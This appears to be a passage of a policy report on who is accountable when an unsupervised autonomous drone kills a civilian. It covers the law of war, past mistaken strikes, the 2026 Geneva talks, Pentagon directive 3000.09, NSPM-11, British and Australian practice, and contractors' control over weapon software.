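The American law professor Michael Schmitt argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that existing law applies to the people who use such weapons. Even if nobody controls a particular attack, whoever decided how to program the weapon is accountable if they programmed it to commit war crimes. A superior who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing is also accountable. Whoever deploys the weapon must also take the precautions that any attack requires.

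Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if an autonomous weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. International criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, but people who launch a drone that then goes out of contact never see the specific target, so only what they did before launch can count against them. He also argues that the law assumes each attack comes from one distinct decision, but a swarm's attacks may come from many machines interacting.

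Schmitt is right that everyone involved in the strike on the harvester is still subject to the law. The captain broke Article 57, and a good record of the settings would prove much of the case against the technical officer, even without video from the drone. But Schmitt's clearest example is a person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes. It is more likely that someone will accept too much risk, and that person may have broken the law without committing a crime that the International Criminal Court could try.

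Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right about the prosecution, but he overstates the importance of the missing video. A pilot who watches the harvester through a camera and honestly mistakes it for a howitzer has not intended to kill a farmer either. The lack of observation hinders the investigation more than the prosecution.

### What happened after mistaken strikes by people

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to US Central Command's investigation, the crew was looking for a building that insurgents were thought to hold. The coordinates led to an open field, so the crew picked a nearby building that roughly matched the description. About a minute before firing, the crew sent that building's coordinates to headquarters, which did not notice that they matched a hospital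 on its list of protected sites.

The investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of war. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties such as reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges, and the military said that the term "war crime" is usually reserved for intentional acts. The charity asked for an independent international investigation, which never took place.

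On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing the car was part of a planned bombing. The crew then fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake. The Air Force's inspector general found that the team had interpreted what it saw to fit what it expected, and that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. He found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

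Both crews had live video, and in both strikes there was time to reconsider. The table adds three other cases, including a 2009 strike near Kunduz that a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered from a command post. He wanted to destroy two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, and an informant had assured him that no civilians were there. German prosecutors closed the case because he had believed this. Much like someone who configures an unsupervised weapon, Klein relied on other people's descriptions of who was in the target area.

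| Strike | Discipline | Prosecution | Payment to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | None | None | $150,000 to $300,000 for each victim |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | None | $4.5 million for the dead and injured |
| Tankers near Kunduz, 2009 | None | Investigated, no charges | $5,000 for each family |
| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | 16 people, including a general | None | About $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury |
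| Car in Kabul, 2021 | None | None | Condolence payments and help with relocation offered |

Nobody stood trial for any of these strikes, so if nobody is prosecuted after an autonomous drone kills a farmer, autonomy will not be the only reason. The payments seem to have depended less on fault than on whether the victims' government could press a claim. Some families of the Iran Air victims were due 50 times as much as families in Kunduz, and China, a major power, secured $4.5 million after a strike that killed three people.

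The sixteen penalties for Kunduz are the strongest example of accountability in the table, and they depended on whether investigators could reconstruct, minute by minute, who had known what. Without a record of the lowered threshold and the patrol's report, an investigation of the harvester strike might not lead even to a reprimand.

### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, which would leave no one to convict under criminal law. She proposed treating such violations as torts, which are civil wrongs that lead to compensation rather than prison. States would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay even if victims could not prove that anyone was at fault. Criminal trials would remain for people who intended harm.

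This suits the harvester case well because the family would need to show whose drone it was and that the attack was a serious violation, but not what the technical officer was thinking. In the original version of the strike, everyone had been careful, so it is less clear that there was any violation to pay for. Crootof's later article of the same name (2022) proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would cover that farmer.

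Whether a state became more careful would depend largely on how much it had to pay. Suppose the ten mistaken attacks in the town kill one person each. At the $6,000 per death that the United States paid in Kunduz, they would cost the army $60,000, which it might treat as a running expense. At $300,000 per death they would cost $3 million, and the finance ministry would probably ask about thresholds. A rich state might still choose to pay rather than prevent the deaths, so payment is a poor substitute for rules about which attacks are allowed.

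States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that use these weapons most have the most to lose. States can record claims without the consent of the state that would pay, as the Council of Europe's Register of Damage for Ukraine shows. Since 2024, the register has collected claims for harm caused by Russia's unlawful acts in Ukraine, but it does not pay them, and nobody has yet made Russia pay.

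### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, or GGE on LAWS, spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement. It adopted its non-binding report on 4 September 2026.

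The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording could cover a great deal. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example. Under the new wording, a sensor in a network might count as part of the weapon merely because it could help to find a target. That would make it harder to tell which owner is responsible for what.

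The details of human control are clearest in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the group had provisionally accepted by December. The draft made clear that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets its target parameters. It also stated that states "should" ensure human judgement and control through several measures:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
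- The people responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks match settings that people already fix before launch, but the list leaves out the threshold. The technical officer could have kept to all four limits and still lowered the threshold to 0.70, although the drone's effects would then have been harder to anticipate. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody could stop in flight would still comply if a clock ended its mission after 40 minutes.

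The draft also had a section on accountability, which would have required states to ensure that individuals were accountable and to keep effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations. Responsibility could not pass to a machine. The section did not specify who should answer for a particular setting, but a state that took it seriously would have needed to decide.

The final text is weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The group removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of traceability is particularly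 unfortunate because it would help investigators find out who lowered a threshold.

Diplomats described other gaps at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, the details of testing, and the practical side of accountability. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on applying human control in practice, so some measures in the December draft may not have survived. The responsible human chain of command was still in the text on 3 September, the day before the group adopted the report, because Armenia welcomed its inclusion that day, according to another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

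At the same meeting, the chair explained why he had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the adopted text gives no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons.

The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. These were a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. As an example of a target the second rule would exclude, the ICRC describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while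 and then goes back to carrying passengers. Nobody can be sure before launch whether the bus will be carrying soldiers or civilians when the weapon arrives.

The howitzer drone would pass the second test because howitzers are military by nature, so the test would not have saved the farmer. But the test would have ruled out sending an autonomous drone to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia.

### The November conference

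The members of the Convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's members, a majority. Jurist reports that during the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

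Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day of the talks. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that by Thursday evening, delegates had put the proposal's main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was still an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

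Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of who objected to what is partly second-hand because the final sessions were closed. It is clear, though, that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. At the September meeting, its delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, argued that the weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. In September, its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with groups of specialists to work out how existing rules apply, and for states to voluntarily share information about their practices.

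The American request has some merit. Lawyers disagree about when a modified weapon needs a new review, and the strike on the harvester shows how much legal responsibility depends on details such as who counts as planning an attack. But the experts had already had three years, and Austria warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the outstanding issues.

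Supporters of a treaty were mostly disappointed. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

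Løvold thinks that serious states should now pursue a treaty outside the Convention, as states did when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States could not veto a separate treaty, so it could include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. But neither country would have to join, and states that do join may leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic countries have left the mine ban since late 2025. South Africa, India and South Korea also warned in September against splitting the talks between forums.

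A treaty that only restated existing law would change little for the farmer's family, since the strike was already unlawful. They would gain more from a duty to record who set the threshold, an investigation by people outside the unit, and a claim for compensation that did not depend on proving intent. The December draft made some provision for investigation, but it left each state to investigate itself and offered the family no compensation. For at least the next two years, each armed force will decide who owns the settings.

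## How armed forces assign ownership

The American rules on autonomous weapons are unusually public, so they are a good place to look for an owner. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also defines such weapons, specifies which officials must approve one and what they must check. Suppose the US Army wanted to field the howitzer drone with nobody watching it.

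### The American approval chain

The drone would need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it.

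At the first review, they verify that the design leaves room for human judgement and that the way the drone selects targets accounts for the risk to everything else. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing. At the second, they verify that the tests covered possible enemy actions, that operators and commanders have adequate training, and that the legal review is complete. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the use of the weapon that could make it fail.

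Many weapons don't need these reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no autonomous mode, so a drone that can choose its own targets needs the review even if crews normally leave that mode off. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone, and target objects rather than people. Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify when defending against missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The howitzer drone fits none of these exemptions because it searches for targets unsupervised.

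In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver doesn't remove the directive's testing requirements or the duty to follow the law of war. Outsiders can't easily check how often officials use it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

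### Who owns the threshold

Several very senior people would have approved the drone before it reached a captain near the front, but they would not have chosen the threshold for the next day's flight over a particular farm. The directive does not assign that choice to anyone by name.

The directive instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase is deliberately flexible. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux argues that the policy covers building these weapons much better than using them. He found the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in the short directive, and he points out that its main instruction to users, to take appropriate care and follow the law, could apply to any weapon.

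The directive does require combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, to use a weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and approval. If the Army had tested the howitzer drone only at thresholds of 0.90 and above, a technical officer who lowered the threshold to 0.70 would be taking the drone outside its tested range, and the unit would probably be breaking the directive. If the tests had included 0.70, only the duty of care would limit the change.

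That duty applies to people who authorise or direct the use of the weapon, or who operate it. The captain clearly authorised the strike on the harvester, and the operator launched the drone. The technical officer changed the number that mattered most but arguably did none of these things.

Other passages in the directive come close to naming an owner. The "owning Component" that monitors the weapon in service can be an entire armed service. The under secretary for research oversees minimum standards of risk and reliability. These standards could rule out a badly unreliable drone, but they can't account for who is harvesting on a given day. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it does not specify who decides what is acceptable in a particular mission.

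In practice, the decision probably falls to the commander who orders the launch. This default is sensible only if the commander understands the score and can change the threshold.

### The rewrite ordered in June

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. As of early December, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had issued the update, though it could have finished it without publishing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must by law tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so they may learn of an update before the public does.

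The memorandum contains conflicting hints about the new version of the directive. The White House wants to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests lighter reviews. But it also wants all military AI to be controllable, which it defines as meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. On a strict reading, the howitzer drone fails this requirement as soon as it is out of contact, though on a looser one it might be enough for the Army to inspect the results and correct the next drone. Whoever rewrites the directive will have to choose between these readings, which could determine whether unsupervised weapons are allowed.

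The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but for protecting civil liberties and privacy, not for how they configure weapons. (It separately limits companies' power to disable or change military AI.)

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes a broader change. It would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The current directive covers only weapon systems, so an American version of Lavender might escape its reviews, even though officers could change who became a target by adjusting a threshold. The proposal would bring such software under review, but it would also make it harder to decide which updates need a new approval, because the software would probably change far more often than a drone's airframe.

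### Gallego's questions and the duty to report waivers

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking him to answer six questions by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies received briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory.

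His most original argument is that an enemy would have a reason to make an American autonomous weapon kill civilians in an allied country, because that country might then restrict American bases or overflights. The enemy could use the kind of false signals discussed earlier to manipulate a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. A threshold that was safe against ordinary clutter might therefore not be safe against someone trying to make the weapon attack a bus.

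Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's main drone warfare office, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Such staff could advise on a threshold without having any power over it, and he did not ask who would set the thresholds.

The U.S. Congress requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, under section 1061 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. The requirement also covers any successor to the directive, so it will still apply after the directive is rewritten. An earlier law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous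 weapons until the end of 2029.

A drone could fly many missions in those 30 days, so the notice may come too late to prevent a mistake. Still, an official who knows that a written explanation is due may be more careful about asking for a waiver, especially an open-ended one.

### The defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which it finished on 10 June. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it by rewriting its directive. It would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are particularly valuable because engineers can use them to find a fault before it kills anyone.

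The draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. If the first two requirements mean every weapon must stay in contact with a supervisor, the howitzer drone would be illegal. If they only mean the design must include a supervised mode, a crew could still switch that mode off. The record-keeping rule would have little effect on a drone that destroys its own records, unless the rule also covered settings stored on the ground.

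The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to keep these weapons out of service. The Republican majority adopted much of the committee's text from a Democratic bill. The committee would also give the Pentagon's operational test office a large role in checking the weapons, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

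None of this was law in early December 2026. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that Congress was still weighing additions to the bill on 3 December. Congress may therefore change or drop the committee's provisions on autonomous weapons before the final vote.

### Deveraux's framework on a supply route

Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define what people must do before launch instead of concentrating on what an operator can do afterward. He proposes four pillars (certification, authority, restrictions and accountability) and applies them to several imaginary missions. In one, loitering drones watch a road the enemy needs to move ammunition and fuel. They may attack if they detect three or more vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier, and they may continue without a communications link if they are deep in enemy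 territory.

Certification means that qualified people plan the mission at the headquarters responsible for it. One proposal would model their training on the Army's course for joint fires observers, soldiers who help direct artillery and air strikes. That course combines classroom work with graded simulations. A single organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation school, would own the doctrine and training.

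Authority determines who may order the launch. Because these drones would fly deep behind enemy lines, the decision might belong to a division or a joint task force, while a brigade or battalion could approve less controversial missions. A written order would set out this authority. In his view, a lawful planning process by certified staff would itself satisfy the requirement for appropriate human judgement.

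The planners would draw restrictions from a checklist covering flight paths, the area of attack, permitted targets and how long the drones may operate without human contact. On the supply road, they might allow attacks only during a friendly offensive. They would also have to explain why the mission needed an autonomous weapon, for instance because jamming made other drones useless.

Accountability would mean reporting and investigating mistakes, and sharing the lessons through a database like the one used for aviation accidents. Deveraux admits that the drones might strike without anyone at headquarters knowing. Reconnaissance would have to check the road afterwards, and drones that found no target would report back, return to base or fly to a designated place to self-destruct. He also argues that an army need not dismiss a commander whenever a mission goes wrong, and this is right if the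 commander decided carefully.

This is much better than "appropriate care", because an investigator could ask who signed the order and which checklist items the staff had completed. The mission is much harder to defend, because three vehicles on a road could be carrying aid or families leaving a town. Elsewhere in the monograph, he suggests that the Pentagon could ban autonomous attacks on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. That ban would probably rule out his own example, since most supply lorries have wheels.

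Requiring three vehicles also adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose the software wrongly identifies 2% of civilian lorries as military, and must identify three military lorries before attacking. If its mistakes were independent, it would misidentify all three lorries in a civilian convoy only 8 times in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). But lorries in an aid convoy are often the same model and colour, so if the software mistakes one for a military lorry, it will probably mistake all of them, and the rate will be closer to 2%. If the drones only count vehicles, without identifying them, any three vehicles will meet the requirement.

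The checklist also leaves out the threshold, as the Geneva draft did. Deveraux recognises that planned attacks near civilians call for more certainty than defending a position about to fall, but he does not require anyone to express that certainty as a number. The checklist needs one more line giving the threshold, the software version it applies to and the name of the person who chose it.

### A manager for buying, testing and repair

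While the directive was due for an update, Hegseth reorganised the offices that would apply it. On 29 June 2026, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), he created a single post to manage small and medium drones, most robot boats, ground robots, and the autonomy and swarming software that runs them. The portfolio excludes the largest weapons programmes.

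The manager reports directly to the deputy secretary and has unusually wide powers, including directing purchases and budgets, setting technical and safety standards, overseeing maintenance and operational testing, deciding when a weapon is ready for mass production, and halting its fielding. These powers exclude "the operational employment of military forces", so the manager can decide how the howitzer drone is built, tested and repaired, but not whether it flies a particular mission.

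Putting purchase, testing and repair under one manager could prevent delays like the one before Dhahran, because the manager could take responsibility for getting corrected software to every unit by a certain date. The manager could also require suppliers to use compatible software, which might have helped prevent the drone boat collision off California.

But Hegseth also wrote that "Speed of execution is paramount". A manager under pressure to produce thousands of drones will have less reason to halt them over a fault that appears only at harvest time. An independent tester would not face the same conflict, but the independent test office has shrunk. The deputy secretary has a similar conflict, because the role includes overseeing the manager, receiving monthly progress reports and deciding whether to waive the senior reviews.

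The Navy has since appointed its own manager. When it announced the post on 5 August, the Department of the Navy (2026) blamed years of fragmented buying practices that "dispersed accountability". The two managers are supposed to work together, but each will need to know who must order the repair when a fault affects both portfolios.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the next stage, an Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer.

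The command does not yet exist in its final form. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, gives these dates:

- By 4 December 2026, the team would issue guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields in robotics.
- By 31 December, it would consult Congress about the command's powers over buying and its other "service-like" authorities.
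- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon would nominate a commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command would reach its initial operational capability.

A new combatant command needs legislation, but under the memo, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own component command. The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in its draft bill, so the idea has some support in Congress.

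The career fields may be the most useful part for anyone who has to set a threshold. An officer who could spend a career with autonomous weapons would have time to see how the weapons' software failed in different places, unlike the Patriot operators whom the Army kept moving to other jobs. The services would still need to record which software version each person knew well.

Combining procurement with operations could also get information to engineers much faster. If a crew reported that the drone confused harvesters with howitzers, the same command could buy a better sensor, pay for retraining and hold back the unrepaired drones. Under the June arrangement, the force using the drone has to send the report to a manager who does not command that force.

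The danger is that everyone in the new command will share the same goal. If the people who chose the drone also test it, use it and investigate its mistakes, they will all have reasons to believe that it works. The second signature has the same problem on a smaller scale. The command would do better to bring together the people who use and repair the weapons, and to leave approval and serious investigations to outsiders.

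It is not yet clear how far the Pentagon will go in either direction. The portfolio manager's memo still keeps operations separate, and there is no settled public account of how that office will fit under or beside the command. For now, a captain with a faulty drone may know whom to ask for a replacement without knowing who can change the drone's threshold for every unit.

### Britain's responsible officers

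Britain has gone further than the United States in naming people who are responsible for AI. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. It requires each major defence organisation, such as the Army, to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether the organisation follows the ministry's ethical principles. Riskier projects need approval at a more senior level.

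If the howitzer drone were British, an investigator would therefore know whom to ask about the decision to develop it with this software. But one senior officer may be responsible for many projects and is unlikely to know which threshold a crew used on a particular day. The commander would still have to answer for the attack.

In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted that people could control a weapon either by supervising it or by setting its operating limits beforehand. If a weapon is unsupervised, only the limits set beforehand can provide the control that the policy demands. Whoever chooses those settings is therefore exercising that control, and it would be logical to name that person too.

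Britain's military safety rules already provide a model for this. After a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, a review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that responsibility for the aircraft's safety had become badly confused. The armed forces then introduced duty holders, named officers who are personally accountable for activities that put lives at risk and must stop those activities if the risk becomes unacceptable. These officers have the knowledge, power and something to lose that a fair owner should have. But their job mainly concerns accidents to military personnel and the public, not the choice of targets in war, so the armed forces would have to extend the role to cover thresholds.

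### Australia's layers of control

Australia puts less weight on one responsible officer. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, it described a nine-stage "system of control" running from the legal framework and design to an evaluation after the weapon's use. The stages in between include testing, legal review, training, and limits on how a force may use the weapon in a particular operation. In the Australian work on command discussed earlier, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues similarly rely on the military unit's own procedures and controls.

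The table compares the three countries' arrangements for a weapon like the howitzer drone. The threshold entries are partly inferences, because none of the three has published a rule assigning the choice of thresholds to a particular post.

| Country | Who sets the threshold | Who approves the weapon | Who changes it in service | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably the commander or specialist staff, within tested limits | Three senior officials, twice, unless the deputy secretary waives the reviews | The service that has it and, for most drones, the portfolio manager; major changes need new approval | Commanders and operators for its use; no named owner for the settings |
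| Britain | Probably the commander or specialist staff, within the limits set for the weapon | Procurement, legal and AI officials, with riskier projects going higher | The project team, under the same AI rules | The Responsible AI Senior Officer for following AI policy; the commander for the attack |
| Australia | Probably the unit, within limits for the operation | Defence officials, after tests and a legal review | Defence officials and engineers, using lessons from the unit | The chain of command, with responsibility spread across the stages |

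Spreading control across nine stages gives people several chances to catch a mistake, but it also lets each of them assume that someone else will. A unit procedure works best when it assigns each task to a specific person. Before launch, for example, one soldier could read the threshold, software version and search area from the drone while another compared them with the signed order. Artillery units use similar independent checks on firing data.

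If the captain's order had specified 0.92, this check would have caught the technical officer's change to 0.70 before the drone took off. It would not have helped if the captain had signed an order specifying 0.70.

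## Whether the manufacturer or the armed force controls changes

A unit can raise the howitzer drone's threshold only if the manufacturer made that setting adjustable. What an army can do with its weapons' software after delivery depends largely on what it bought, and the person accountable for a weapon may have to rely on a company to fix it.

### Who holds which power after delivery

Four powers matter once the drone is in service: restricting how the army uses it, changing its software, switching it off, and inspecting and repairing it.

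A company that sells artillery shells normally has no say in where the buyer fires them. But software usually comes with a licence, which can forbid uses that are technically possible.

The manufacturer usually keeps the power to change the software. Armies often receive only the compiled program, which people can hardly read, and not the source code that programmers edit. To correct learned software such as the drone's classifier, an army would also need the training data and training tools.

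A company's power to switch off its software depends on where the software runs. The company can at any moment cut off a service that runs on its own equipment. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The howitzer drone carries its own software and flies without a link, so its maker could not stop it in flight. But the maker could ground the whole fleet if the software needed a new licence key every month. It could also withhold updates until the enemy's jamming made the drones useless.

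The manufacturer and the armed force usually share the power to inspect and repair. A crew can replace a propeller or read a fault code, while the company keeps the design data and the best diagnostic tools.

| Power | Who normally holds it after delivery | What can shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict uses | The armed force | Licence terms that forbid certain uses |
| Change the software | The maker | Delivery of source code, training data and tools, with the right to use them |
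| Switch it off | Whoever runs the computer it depends on | Remote access, licence keys, or dependence on updates |
| Inspect and repair | The armed force for simple faults, the maker for difficult ones | Rights to technical data, and delivery of that data |

### Rights in software and data

Under the Pentagon's standard contract clauses, the government's rights in software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights and can change the software or give it to anyone. If the government and the company both paid, the government can normally have other companies modify the software for government work, and after five years its rights become unlimited. If only the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower, but it can modify the software for its own use and let certain contractors correct faults. For commercial software,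 the government generally accepts the licence that other customers get.

These rights are of little use without the material they apply to. An army may have the right to edit the source code but no copy of it, because the contract did not require the company to deliver one. By the time the army asks for a copy, the company may be the only possible supplier and can charge a high price.

Suppose the drone's maker started with a commercial image-recognition network, and the Army paid to retrain it on 20,000 pictures of howitzers. The Army might have strong rights in the pictures but only an ordinary licence for the commercial network. If the maker then went bankrupt, another company could have the pictures but no permission to modify the network. Officials wrote the standard clauses for programs and manuals, and it is less clear how they apply to a network's learned parameters. A contract for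 the drone should therefore list the parameters, training data and test results by name.

### The military right to repair

American soldiers have complained for years that contracts stop them from fixing their own equipment. The government normally gets unlimited rights in the technical data it needs for maintenance, except detailed manufacturing data, even if the company paid for the development. Companies and the armed forces disagree about where maintenance ends and manufacturing begins. In 2025, Army officials said the Army could make a small control knob for a Black Hawk helicopter screen for about $15 but had to buy a whole new screen assembly for $47,000.

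Hegseth told the Army in April 2025 to seek repair rights in new and existing contracts. That July, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have required contractors to give the armed forces fair access to parts, tools and repair information. Both chambers put right-to-repair provisions in their drafts of the 2026 defence act, but negotiators removed them in December 2025. They also removed a House proposal that repair campaigners feared would make the military pay for repair data by subscription. The 2027 defence bill is unfinished, so the armed forces still have to bargain for repair rights contract by contract.

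Defence companies argue that a broad right would expose their trade secrets and discourage smaller firms from selling to the Pentagon. This is a fair concern, since the data a mechanic needs to make a knob might help a competitor make the whole screen. But the Army could agree to use the data only for repairs, and the companies could still charge for it.

A right designed for parts such as knobs would help much less with the howitzer drone. A manual can explain how to replace a part, but nobody can write one for making a neural network stop confusing harvesters with howitzers. If every unit could retrain its own drones, an army could soon have twenty versions of the software, none of them properly tested. It would be safer to give the right to retrain them to one engineering centre for the whole service.

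### What NSPM-11 settles

NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of the autonomy directive, deals most directly with switching off and changing software. In it, the White House told national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

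A company's promise never to use a remote off switch would not satisfy this rule, because the company would still be able to use it. The rule is sensible for a weapon, since an enemy who broke into the company's network could use the same switch.

As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. The head of an agency can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

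It is less clear whether a company may still restrict uses by contract. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell, interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not state this directly. The answer depends on whether a licence term counts as a capability to "prevent use", even when the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

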